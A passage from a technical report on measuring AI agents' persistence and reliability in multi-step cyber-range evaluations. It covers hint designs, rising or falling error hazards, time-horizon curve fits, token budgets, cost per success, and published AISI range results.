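Guided and unguided runs need the same total budget. Otherwise, guided runs may do better because they get more attempts, as could have happened in Cybench. If the guidance is a series of subtasks, the agent should be free to divide the total budget among them.

Evaluators should fix the hints, their timing and the main outcome before the runs begin. The main outcome should be whether the agent reaches the checkpoint the hint targets, because later failures can hide the hint's effect on end-to-end success. Delivery should not depend on an evaluator's impression that a run is stuck, since that would send hints mainly to the weaker runs. *Beyond End-to-End Success* stored digital fingerprints of the messages so that any change would be noticed. If the researchers had rewritten the useful message to suit Gemini 3.7 Flash, they might never have discovered that the original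 harmed its performance.

The rules for excluding runs need the same treatment. The plan for the Gemini 2.5 Flash experiment did not cover runs cut short by technical faults. Before looking at the outcomes, the researchers decided to exclude these runs. They then tested the result under the most extreme assumptions about the five missing placebo runs, and it remained highly significant in every case.

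Each model needs its own test, because a hint that removes one model's main obstacle may be useless or harmful to another. When comparing two models, evaluators should also consider how much each can improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed the value in 98.9% of placebo runs, so no hint could have raised that rate by more than 1.1 percentage points. A small gain from such a high starting rate does not mean that the model ignores hints.

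To test persistence, an evaluator could save a run partway through and continue it from that point three times, once with a reminder of something the agent had already learned, once with a placebo and once with a new fact. All three continuations would share the same history and remaining budget. If the reminder helps more than the placebo, the agent had probably lost track of something it knew. If only the new fact helps, incomplete reconnaissance is the more likely cause.

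Such a test needs many pairs. Five pairs cannot reach the usual 5% significance level, because p is 0.0625 even if all five favor the reminder. If a reminder raises success from 40% to 60%, and the two runs in a pair are otherwise independent, roughly 100 pairs give an 80% chance of a significant result. On The Last Ones, 200 runs at AISI's full budget could use 20 billion tokens. Continuing from saved points uses fewer tokens because the agent does not repeat the early steps. The saved points should come from many runs, because 100 continuations of one run would show only whether reminders help in that situation.

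Choosing the reminder can also give away part of the answer. A long log may contain hundreds of facts, and an evaluator who repeats the one the agent needs next reveals which fact is important. The evaluator can avoid this by repeating everything the agent has found so far, in the order the agent found it.

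## Testing whether errors become more likely as a run continues

An agent with the same chance of failing at every step still completes fewer long attacks than short ones, so lower success on longer attacks is no evidence that an agent gets worse as a run goes on. To test for that, an evaluator has to measure the hazard, which is the chance that a run fails at a given point if it hasn't failed already, and see whether it rises over the run.

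A rising hazard would make forecasts for longer chains too optimistic. Suppose the chance of failure starts at about 1% per step and climbs steadily to 3% at step 32, so that the agent completes 52% of 32-step attacks. An evaluator who assumed a constant hazard would predict 27% success over 64 steps. If the climb continued, the true figure would be 14%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models long chains of reasoning this way, with an error rate at step d of:

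ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

Here ε₀ is the initial error rate, and γ/L sets how fast it grows. Over n steps the growth adds up to a term proportional to n², so it has little effect on short chains. The effect was still modest over the 60 steps the study measured.

The hazard can also rise when the agent's behavior does not change. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a run that is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If contaminated runs never recover, the hazard is zero at the first step, 1% at the tenth and 2.4% at the fiftieth, because a growing share of the surviving runs carry an error. About 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, the hazard levels off near 0.5% and about 60% of runs survive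 100 steps. A rising hazard may therefore reflect unrepaired errors, even if the agent is no more likely to introduce an error at step 50 than at step 1.

### Lengthening a task without making its steps harder

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge and then made it longer. The model receives a dictionary that maps common words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant success rate would have to be about 95.5% per turn to produce that result, well below the model's near-perfect accuracy on the first turn.

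The models answered without writing out any reasoning first. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on individual turns still fell as the task continued. The growing length of the text might have confused the models, or earlier mistakes in the text might have led to more mistakes.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct record, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this further drop self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after many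 errors another error is likely. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct record, but they too became less accurate when the record contained errors.

The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. Most other evidence lacks this control. Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, whose edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failed edits may have occurred on harder problems. Better evidence comes from repeated runs of a tool-use benchmark, compared with the model and task held fixed. One departure from the usual sequence of calls raised the chance of another on the next call by 22.7 percentage points.

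Self-conditioning cannot cause the first error of a run, because the agent has no earlier errors to imitate. If a single mistake always ended an intrusion, self-conditioning would therefore have no effect on success. It matters in practice because runs that continue after mistakes accumulate failed attempts and unnoticed errors. Under the definitions used here, an agent that succeeds less often because of this accumulation has lost persistence, although the loss appears in the logs as a lower success rate on later attempts.

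### Which errors increase

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a model Sinha and colleagues had also used, on a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step the model increased a counter by one, copied a code, added two numbers, and had to flag any record whose code had appeared before. Each component was scored separately over 20 runs. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and adding stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step, though the data do not rule out a rise. Only the hazard for recognizing duplicates clearly increased, from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

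Even this increase does not show that the model got worse at the same task. When a code reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The additional errors came from duplicates 150 or 300 steps apart, most of which could only occur late, and from new codes that the model wrongly flagged as duplicates once it had seen many others. A late step in an intrusion may be harder for the same reason, for instance if it needs a password the agent found near the beginning.

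Serval also set the counter in the model's own record ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong value 16 to 20 steps later. This differs from self-conditioning because the model did each new addition correctly. Similarly, an intrusion agent that writes down the wrong machine name and then uses it ten times has made one error. An evaluator who counts ten will overestimate how much earlier errors make later ones more likely.

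Irrelevant text also disrupted the count. When Serval inserted an unrelated passage before every step, the model lost count in all 20 runs. In a 200-step follow-up, it lost count in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text, but in none when an exact reminder of the count came before each message. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, and four of those eight later lost it again. An evaluator who tests persistence with one reminder and sees no effect may therefore have given too few reminders.

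### Reasoning models and newer evidence

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may lead a model to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. The scaffold also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have processed each turn independently.

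They also measured how many additions a reasoning model could perform in one response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error in 10,000 additions. This does not test a long run, because the model received all the words at once and never had to act on an outside result.

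Later studies cast doubt on whether reasoning solves the problem in general. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts into the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. The effect did not disappear when a model was told that the earlier attempt was wrong, or when it successfully checked the attempt itself.

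There is also evidence that models can carry exact information over many steps. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, calculate MD5, a standard procedure that converts a text into a 32-character code. The calculation takes 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to pass four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. With one provider, it produced the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that gave an answer, which corresponds to a constant success rate of 99.75% per call.

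Another 71 runs with that provider gave no answer, and nearly half of those stopped within the first 24 calls. The researchers aborted some of them during development, so the true failure rate is unclear, but many failures evidently came early. Seven long runs that failed all skipped the same eight of the 64 rounds, which no successful run did. Neither pattern looks like a gradual loss of reliability.

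When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, success collapsed. Sinha and colleagues had suggested that removing it might protect a model from its past mistakes. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both may be right, but a comparison of hazards between agents needs to report what each scaffold keeps in context.

Two benchmarks with more recent models show lower scores on longer work. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for simulated three-dimensional scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step tasks was roughly a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that the accuracy of models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell as a data analysis session went on. Neither result establishes a rising hazard, because a constant hazard also lowers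 scores on tasks with more steps, and later questions in an analysis session may depend on more earlier results.

### What a bookkeeping task can show about an intrusion

The running total is a good test of one part of persistence, keeping track of information, because each step requires the same skill. In an intrusion, the agent also has to choose among many actions, and several routes may lead to the objective. It gets feedback that the running-total task does not give, since a rejected password is an obvious failure, whereas a wrong sum looks like any other number. The agent can also save important facts in a file, so a model that loses track of the total in its own text might do better in a range.

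The remedies do not transfer easily either. Sinha and colleagues found that showing the model only its most recent turns improved its performance, but this works because each total in their task depends only on the one before. In an intrusion, the same policy could delete a password that the agent needs later. Clearing a failed attempt from the context has a similar drawback because it also discards the diagnosis, as *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out.

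Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of self-conditioning in failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on research questions, 33% in simulated online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning. In many of these runs, the agent repeated an earlier mistake until it ran out of options. That is compatible with self-conditioning, but an agent may also repeat a mistake because it does not know what else to try.

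Stronger models probably repeat failed actions less often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) covers samples of failed runs by two older models on tasks that included some cybersecurity. Repeating failed actions accounted for 12 of 31 failures by GPT-4 but only 2 of 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. Giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's. The samples are not strictly comparable because o1's failures were on harder tasks, but they suggest that one weakness in persistence can replace another.

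The controlled experiments show that past errors can cause new ones, and that this depends strongly on the model and the scaffold. None measured the size of this effect in a cyber range.

### Reading the hazard from time horizons

Another approach uses results that evaluators already have. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. They then ran each AI agent about eight times per task. For each agent, they fitted a curve to its success rate against the human time:

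success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as t increases, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

Ord's constant-hazard model fits these data about as well. Under that model, the probability of success halves each time the task gets longer by the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough to 32%, given the noise in the data.

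Across models, however, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts a factor of only 3.1. A Weibull curve can accommodate the difference. It has a second parameter, κ, that lets the hazard change with time:

success = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The parameter λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is greater than 1, and falls if κ is less than 1. The ratio of the two horizons becomes 0.32^(1/κ), so horizons that differ by a factor of four to six correspond to a κ of about 0.8 to 0.6.

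Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data. According to Ord, κ was below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. That consistency persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard.

The choice of curve makes a large difference for tasks much longer or shorter than the 50% horizon. On a task four times the horizon, a constant hazard gives a 6% success rate and a κ of 0.6 gives 20%. On a task one-tenth the horizon, the rates are 93% and 84%. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but their estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of about 20. Ord concluded that such high-reliability horizons are deeply uncertain.

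### How easy and hard tasks imitate a falling hazard

As explained earlier, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall even when it is constant within each task. METR's data could have this problem because Kwa and colleagues noted that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models.

Zhao showed that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, falling, constant and rising hazards within tasks can all produce exactly the same METR-type curve, so the curve can't be used to tell them apart. More data of the same kind would not help, but repeated runs of each task can.

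Consider an agent that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Here are three possible explanations:

- Half the tasks at each length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for each hour of a hard one, so the hazard in each task is constant.
- All tasks are equally hard, and the hazard falls. The agent gets through the first hour 60% of the time, the second 75% of the time, and each of the next two 86% of the time.
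- Each task has a fixed breaking point. The agent always succeeds if the task ends before that point and always fails otherwise, so the hazard rises abruptly.

The chance that two runs of the same two-hour task both succeed is different in each case:

| Explanation | One run, 1 hour | One run, 2 hours | One run, 4 hours | Two runs of a 2-hour task both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard tasks, constant hazard | 60% | 45% | 33% | 33% |
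| Equal tasks, falling hazard | 60% | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| Fixed breaking points, rising hazard | 60% | 45% | 33% | 45% |

In the first row, an easy two-hour task has an 81% chance of success and a hard one 9%. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is the average of 0.81² and 0.09², or 33%. This equals the success rate on four-hour tasks because, when the hazard is constant, two runs of a two-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a four-hour task. If the hazard rises within a task, the second half of a long run is riskier than a fresh start, so two short runs both succeed more often than one long run does. If the hazard falls, two short runs both succeed less often.

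Zhao turned this comparison into a measure, θ. An agent's chance of succeeding twice at a task equals its chance of succeeding once at a task 2^θ times as long. A θ of 1 means that the hazard is constant, a smaller value that it rises and a larger value that it falls. (In a model where each task has a Weibull hazard with shape k, θ is 1/k.)

### Repeated runs in METR's data

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's results, with 170 and 228 tasks. In none of the main analyses was a model's 95% interval for θ entirely above 1, so the fall that the Weibull fits had suggested did not appear. Many intervals were entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. The table counts these among frontier models, defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes:

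| Runs or tasks included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed with human attempts | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5 in the older release, Zhao estimated θ at 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54) using only runs from different batches. The model succeeded in both of two runs at a task about as often as it succeeded in one run at a task 1.2 times as long. If the hazard were constant, the second task would be twice as long. Zhao also cites an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian in which a model's runs on the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

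The last row of the table is a serious problem for the conclusion that hazards rise. If the result for the newer release depends on how METR obtained the human times, it may be due to errors in those times or differences between the two groups of tasks.

The method also needs several assumptions that the data cannot confirm:

- Given the task, the runs must be independent. Comparing runs from different batches does not remove faults that affect every batch. Zhao's test for shared faults was weak, and would usually have missed a moderate correlation.
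- The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. METR's decisions about which tasks to run again must not have disturbed that mix.
- METR's type of curve must describe the success rates correctly.
- A long task must behave like a shorter one that continues. METR never tested one task at two lengths, and its eight-hour tasks are different projects from its one-hour tasks.

If the last assumption is wrong, a θ below 1 may only mean that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Even if all the assumptions hold, the hazard can rise for reasons other than poor persistence. An agent that lacks the skill for one late step will do well until that step and then fail there every time, as in the example with fixed breaking points.

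### Testing one attack chain at several lengths

Zhao concludes that settling the question requires repeated runs of the same task at several lengths. For an intrusion, an evaluator could take a 32-step chain and measure success after 8, 16, 24 and 32 steps. If every step has a checkpoint, the full runs already provide these measurements. Separate shorter runs would show whether the agent acts differently when it expects a longer task.

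The nearest existing example is RangeBench, the set of three-machine chains from Jiang and colleagues. The hazard appears to fall during a run, since Kimi-K3's completion rates correspond to a hazard of 26% at the first machine and 13% at each of the next two. But the chains differ in difficulty, and each model attempted each version of a chain only once at each level of information.

The runs on the four network sizes could serve as approximate repeats of each chain. If the hazard were constant within each chain, two runs would both compromise the first machine as often as one run compromised two machines, which was 64.2% for Kimi-K3. But because the machines in a chain have different vulnerabilities, two runs' results on the same first machine will tend to agree more than one run's results on two machines. This would look like a rising hazard even if the agent were equally reliable throughout.

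To separate the difficulty of a step from its position in the run, the evaluator also has to start some runs later in the chain. For example, some runs could start at step 1, some at step 17 and some at step 25, each with a correct state and briefing. The agent would then attempt steps 25 to 32 after 24, 8 or 0 earlier steps. Steps 25 to 32 should be ones that the agent usually completes from a correct start. If its completion rate on them is 97% when it starts at step 25 but 90% when it starts at step 1, errors have become more likely as the run continued.

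Runs that reach step 25 are probably better than average, so this comparison may hide a real decline. The evaluator can reduce the problem by repairing the network after a failure and letting the agent continue with its history intact, so that every run reaches the last eight steps. Repaired runs are useful for comparing steps, but they do not count toward end-to-end success.

A regression can combine the results from all the steps. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used one to estimate the chance that an agent ended an episode at each of 20 steps. Adapted to a cyber range, it would be:

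log-odds of failing at a step = a constant for that step + β × steps since the start of the run

The constants account for differences in difficulty, and a positive β means that the hazard rises with time. With a β of 0.05, each earlier step raises the odds of failure by about 5%, so a 3% failure rate becomes about 9% after 24 steps. If every run started at step 1, the agent would always reach a given step after the same number of earlier steps, and the regression could not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time.

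The number of runs needed depends on how strongly results within a run are correlated. To distinguish a 97% success rate from 90% at a single step, an evaluator needs about 190 runs that reach that step from each starting point. Combining eight similar steps could reduce this to about 24 runs if their results were independent, but they rarely are. As with other staged starts, every condition also needs a similar token budget for the steps being compared.

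If the hazard rises, altering the run's history can help explain why. The evaluator could continue the run from one saved point with its original history, with the failed attempts replaced by neutral text of the same length, and with the whole history replaced by a short, correct summary. If the neutral text reduced errors, that would suggest that past errors were causing new ones. If only the summary reduced them, that would point to the length of the history.

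To compare how well two models recover from errors, the evaluator should insert the same error into both models' runs. Errors the models make on their own are not comparable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes may be left with the harder ones, as *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) notes.

The same design can show whether a newer model does better because it is more skilled or more persistent. If it does better on the last eight steps even when both models start at step 25, it is more skilled at those steps. If it does better on them only after both models have worked through many earlier steps, it is more persistent. The evaluator should repeat the test on several chains, since one chain may contain a step that depends heavily on something the agent learned early.

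## Changing the token budget and reading published range results

An evaluator can also keep the model, scaffold and attack fixed and change only the token budget. If success rises with the budget, the simplest explanation is that the extra tokens allowed more attempts. The budget also affects every published range result, so two scores are comparable only if their budgets are similar.

### What more attempts can do

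The retry formulas given earlier show how far extra attempts alone can raise the completion rate of a step. Here are three imaginary agents:

| Agent | One attempt | Five attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3, r = 0.95 | 30% | 78% | 90% |
| q = 0.3, r = 0.5 | 30% | 46% | 46% |
| q = 0.8, r = 0.5 | 80% | 89% | 89% |

With no limit, the top-row agent does as well as the bottom-row agent, although its attempts succeed far less often. With one attempt, the top-row agent does no better than the middle-row agent. A low score on a small budget therefore points to low skill, and a large rise as the budget grows points to good recovery. A small rise is harder to interpret, because a skilled agent has few failures left to recover from.

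If an evaluator knows the success rate for one attempt (q) and the rate with no limit (p), rearranging the retry formula gives the recovery rate:

r = (p − q) / (p(1 − q))

For the agent in the top row, this is 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.7), or 95%.

The calculation fails if the larger budget also improves each attempt. Suppose an agent never retries but uses the extra tokens to prepare more carefully, which raises its success rate from 30% to 78%. The formula would give it a recovery rate of 88%, though the true rate is zero. To rule this out, the evaluator has to count the attempts in the logs and compare first-attempt success under the small and large budgets. If first attempts succeed equally often under both budgets, the gain came from later attempts.

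Limiting how much the model can reason before each response removes part of the problem. The main experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per response at every total budget. But an agent with a larger total budget could still take more actions, such as reconnaissance, before its first serious attempt at a step.

The number of actions a token budget allows also depends on the scaffold. The model rereads its history on each pass through the loop, and AISI's budgets count that input. If the history averages 65,000 tokens, 100 million tokens allow about 1,500 passes. A scaffold that kept the history half as long would allow roughly 3,000, but could lose more details.

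Evaluators can calculate success rates for several budgets from one set of runs by recording how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded, then counting the successes by 10 million tokens, 20 million and so on. The resulting curve can never fall, so evaluators cannot use it to detect any harm from a larger budget. The results for smaller budgets are also valid only if the agent would have acted in the same way under those limits, which is doubtful if the scaffold shows the agent how much of its budget remains.

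### The experiment by AISI and Irregular

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint experiment with Irregular on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method. Older models tended to stop improving early because they lost track of their state or failed to recover from errors. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

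About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but helped the newer ones more. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about five points per doubling.

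A single step with a constant q and r would not produce such a steady gain. For the agent in the top row of the table above, going from one attempt to two adds 20 points, but going from eight to 16 adds only three. A steady gain over many doublings is more likely to come from a mixture of tasks, some of which need far more tokens than others. The curve therefore depends on the set of tasks as well as the agent.

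The late successes do not prove persistence either. Suppose that every million tokens spent on a task gives a 1% chance of solving it, throughout a run. Five runs would all fail 61% of the time if each were limited to 10 million tokens, but only 8% of the time if each had 50 million. The task would have about an even chance of first being solved between those limits, even if the agent did nothing special late in a run. The agent would still have to keep working at the same rate for 50 million tokens, which many older models could not do.

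AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. The models ran in the same type of scaffold, so the larger gains for newer models suggest that the model matters. But a newer model may also write better summaries during compaction, in which case the gain depends on both. An evaluator could test this by running an older and a newer model with and without compaction. AISI also warns that its samples were too small for precise success rates. It adds that METR's results suggest larger budgets may not help as much on some software tasks.

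### New tasks, fewer tokens or more reliable success

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a later AISI analysis, divides the improvement between model generations into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for those tasks, and reliability is the share of runs that solve them. On 71 CTF tasks, newer models improved on all three measures. Across the six benchmarks in the analysis, reach and reliability improved more consistently than efficiency.

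None of the three measures isolates skill or persistence. A model may solve a new task because it has learned a technique or because it searches for longer. It may need fewer tokens because fewer of its attempts fail or because it writes less. The token count at which a model first solves a task is more informative. If a newer model solves the task within a million tokens and an older one still fails after 50 million, greater persistence is unlikely to explain the difference.

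The same analysis compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget on five benchmarks outside security, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Ten short runs did better on average, by 19 points on a set of expert questions but by only three points on both research-level mathematics and software engineering. The advantage was smaller for newer models. On the mathematics problems, three of the six models did worse with ten short runs.

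This is some evidence that newer models make better use of a long run. However, a model that usually succeeds on its first run has less to gain from more runs, and the mathematics set had only 12 problems. On a cyber range, dividing the budget among several runs would also be unfair, because each new run would repeat the early steps.

An evaluator could avoid that repetition by saving the network's state at one difficult step. One run would continue from there with 10 million tokens, while five others would start from the same state with a short briefing and 2 million tokens each. If the five short runs produce at least one success more often than the long run succeeds, the accumulated history may be harming the agent, or the agent may be stuck on one approach. If the long run does better, the agent is probably learning from its failures, although the step may just need more than 2 million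 tokens.

### When the curve becomes flat

If more tokens stop helping, the agent may have almost no chance of succeeding at the current step, or it may no longer be making usable attempts. The reason a run ended helps distinguish these cases. On three of the benchmarks outside security, at least 92% of failed runs ended because the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. A larger budget would not have helped those runs under the same rules.

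*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures how fast success is still growing at the end of the budget:

growth = (success at the limit − success at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below one point counts as a plateau. All ten models tested on the CTF tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview had plateaued.

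With 32 steps and five runs per model, this threshold is very sensitive. One additional step in one run raises average progress by 0.6 points, which corresponds to a growth rate of about two points. A plateau therefore means that none of the five runs completed another step between 50 and 100 million tokens, while "still improving" may mean that one run completed one more step.

The analysis suggests that Sonnet 4.5 plateaued because it lacked capability. The newer Mythos Preview completed most of the steps, and its successful runs completed all of them. Its unfinished runs had stalled, so a somewhat larger token budget would probably not have helped. The earlier version of Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens.

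Feedback can also affect these curves. In the cyber tests, agents received feedback on whether they had completed the whole task, but not on partial progress. On the expert questions, repeated submissions added 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and nine when they did not. Noticing a failure is part of recovery, and an agent that receives such feedback does not have to do this itself. In a range, feedback on whether the whole task is complete would mainly help an agent that wrongly believes it has finished.

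### Cost per success

A large budget may raise success but waste money on hopeless runs. Irregular therefore proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose that nine of 20 runs eventually solve a task, one after 4 million tokens, four after 8 million, three after 15 million and one after 35 million. The other runs continue to the limit:

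| Token limit per run | Successes | Total tokens | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 | 99 million | 99 million |
| 10 million | 5 | 186 million | 37 million |
| 20 million | 8 | 321 million | 40 million |
| 50 million | 9 | 666 million | 74 million |

As the token budget grows, the cost per success starts high because almost every run fails, then falls, and finally rises as failed runs use up the larger budget. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks. An attacker with limited money would stop at the budget with the lowest cost per success, but the model can succeed more often with a larger one. In the example, a limit of 10 million tokens would miss four of the nine successes.

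The number of tokens used per success is a poor measure of persistence. If the agent had given up on the 11 failed runs in the example after 20 million tokens each, this number would fall from 74 million to 37 million at the highest limit. An agent that gives up sooner can therefore score better on this measure if it gives up only on runs that would have failed anyway.

The cost per run is modest. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most of the expense comes from repeating many tasks enough times to measure success rates precisely.

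### Time horizons under a token limit

AISI also calculates time horizons like METR's for isolated security tasks. Experts estimate how long each task would take a human, and AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

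The token limit keeps the results comparable over time, but it favors models that need fewer tokens, so two models that could both solve a task with a larger budget may have different horizons. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their horizons. Even with the limit, the estimates for the strongest models depend on six tasks that take humans at least eight hours, and the longest takes 12 hours.

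GPT-5.5 solved five of those six tasks on every attempt within the token limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. This clearly shows that the model had the skills for the sixth task and had failed because it ran out of tokens. Testing more tasks with and without the limit would show how much of a model's measured weakness is due to the limit.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

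Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. The earlier version completed it in three of ten runs and the newer one in six of ten. The 95% confidence intervals for these success rates, roughly 11–60% and 31–83%, overlap widely. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

An evaluator needs about 40 runs of each model to distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 60%. At the price of the Opus runs, 80 runs for two models would cost around $6,800. A government institute could afford that, though the runs would also take time and staff.

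The earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but three of its runs completed all 32 and the other seven averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished, averaged 16, only slightly fewer than Mythos Preview's failed runs. The split between Mythos Preview's runs may come from a difficult step shortly after the middle of the attack, which it passed only sometimes, or from some runs going wrong early and never recovering. The number of runs that completed each step would show whether failures clustered at one point.

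AISI's progress chart shows the average, lowest and highest number of completed steps at each token count. For some older models, AISI made 15 runs to 10 million tokens but only five to 100 million. If those five were better than the rest, the average would jump at 10 million tokens even if no run completed a step there, so a bend in the curve at that point is weak evidence about how the agent uses its budget.

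GLM-5.2's results are more useful for planning a follow-up. The model reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. It evidently had no general difficulty with the first third of the attack. Starting it at step 12 from a correct state would show whether it lacked the skill for that step or had missed something earlier.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The earlier Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never finished, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version finished in three of ten runs. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the attack has only seven steps. To match the newer version's results, a constant completion rate per step would have to be 84%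 on Cooling Tower and 98% on The Last Ones. The number of steps is a poor guide to how hard a range is, because designers may divide one attack more finely than another and some steps are much harder than others.

### Perfect on long tasks but not on the range

Mythos Preview solved the six longest isolated tasks on every attempt, with 2.5 million tokens each. These tasks each take a human at least eight hours, whereas a step of The Last Ones takes about 38 minutes on average (20 hours over 32 steps). The range also allowed slightly more tokens per step, about 3.1 million. If human time and token allowance were all that mattered, the model should have completed nearly every run. Its failures suggest that chaining the steps made it less successful.

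This falls short of proof because AISI usually ran each isolated task five times, which would make 30 successes in 30 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend down to about 89%. A per-step completion rate of 96.3% falls within that interval and would reduce success over 32 steps to 30%. The perfect record is therefore compatible with chaining not lowering per-step success at all.

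The six tasks also differ from the steps of the range, and how long a task takes a human is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. On AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded only 73% of the time, even with 50 million tokens. If four steps of The Last Ones were as hard as those tasks and the model never failed at the others, it would finish 28% of its runs. That would match the earlier version's result with no loss of persistence.

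AISI also doesn't specify which version of Mythos Preview achieved the perfect record. To estimate how much chaining the steps reduces performance, AISI would have to test the same version on the range's own steps, starting each from a correct state.

### Zero Energy

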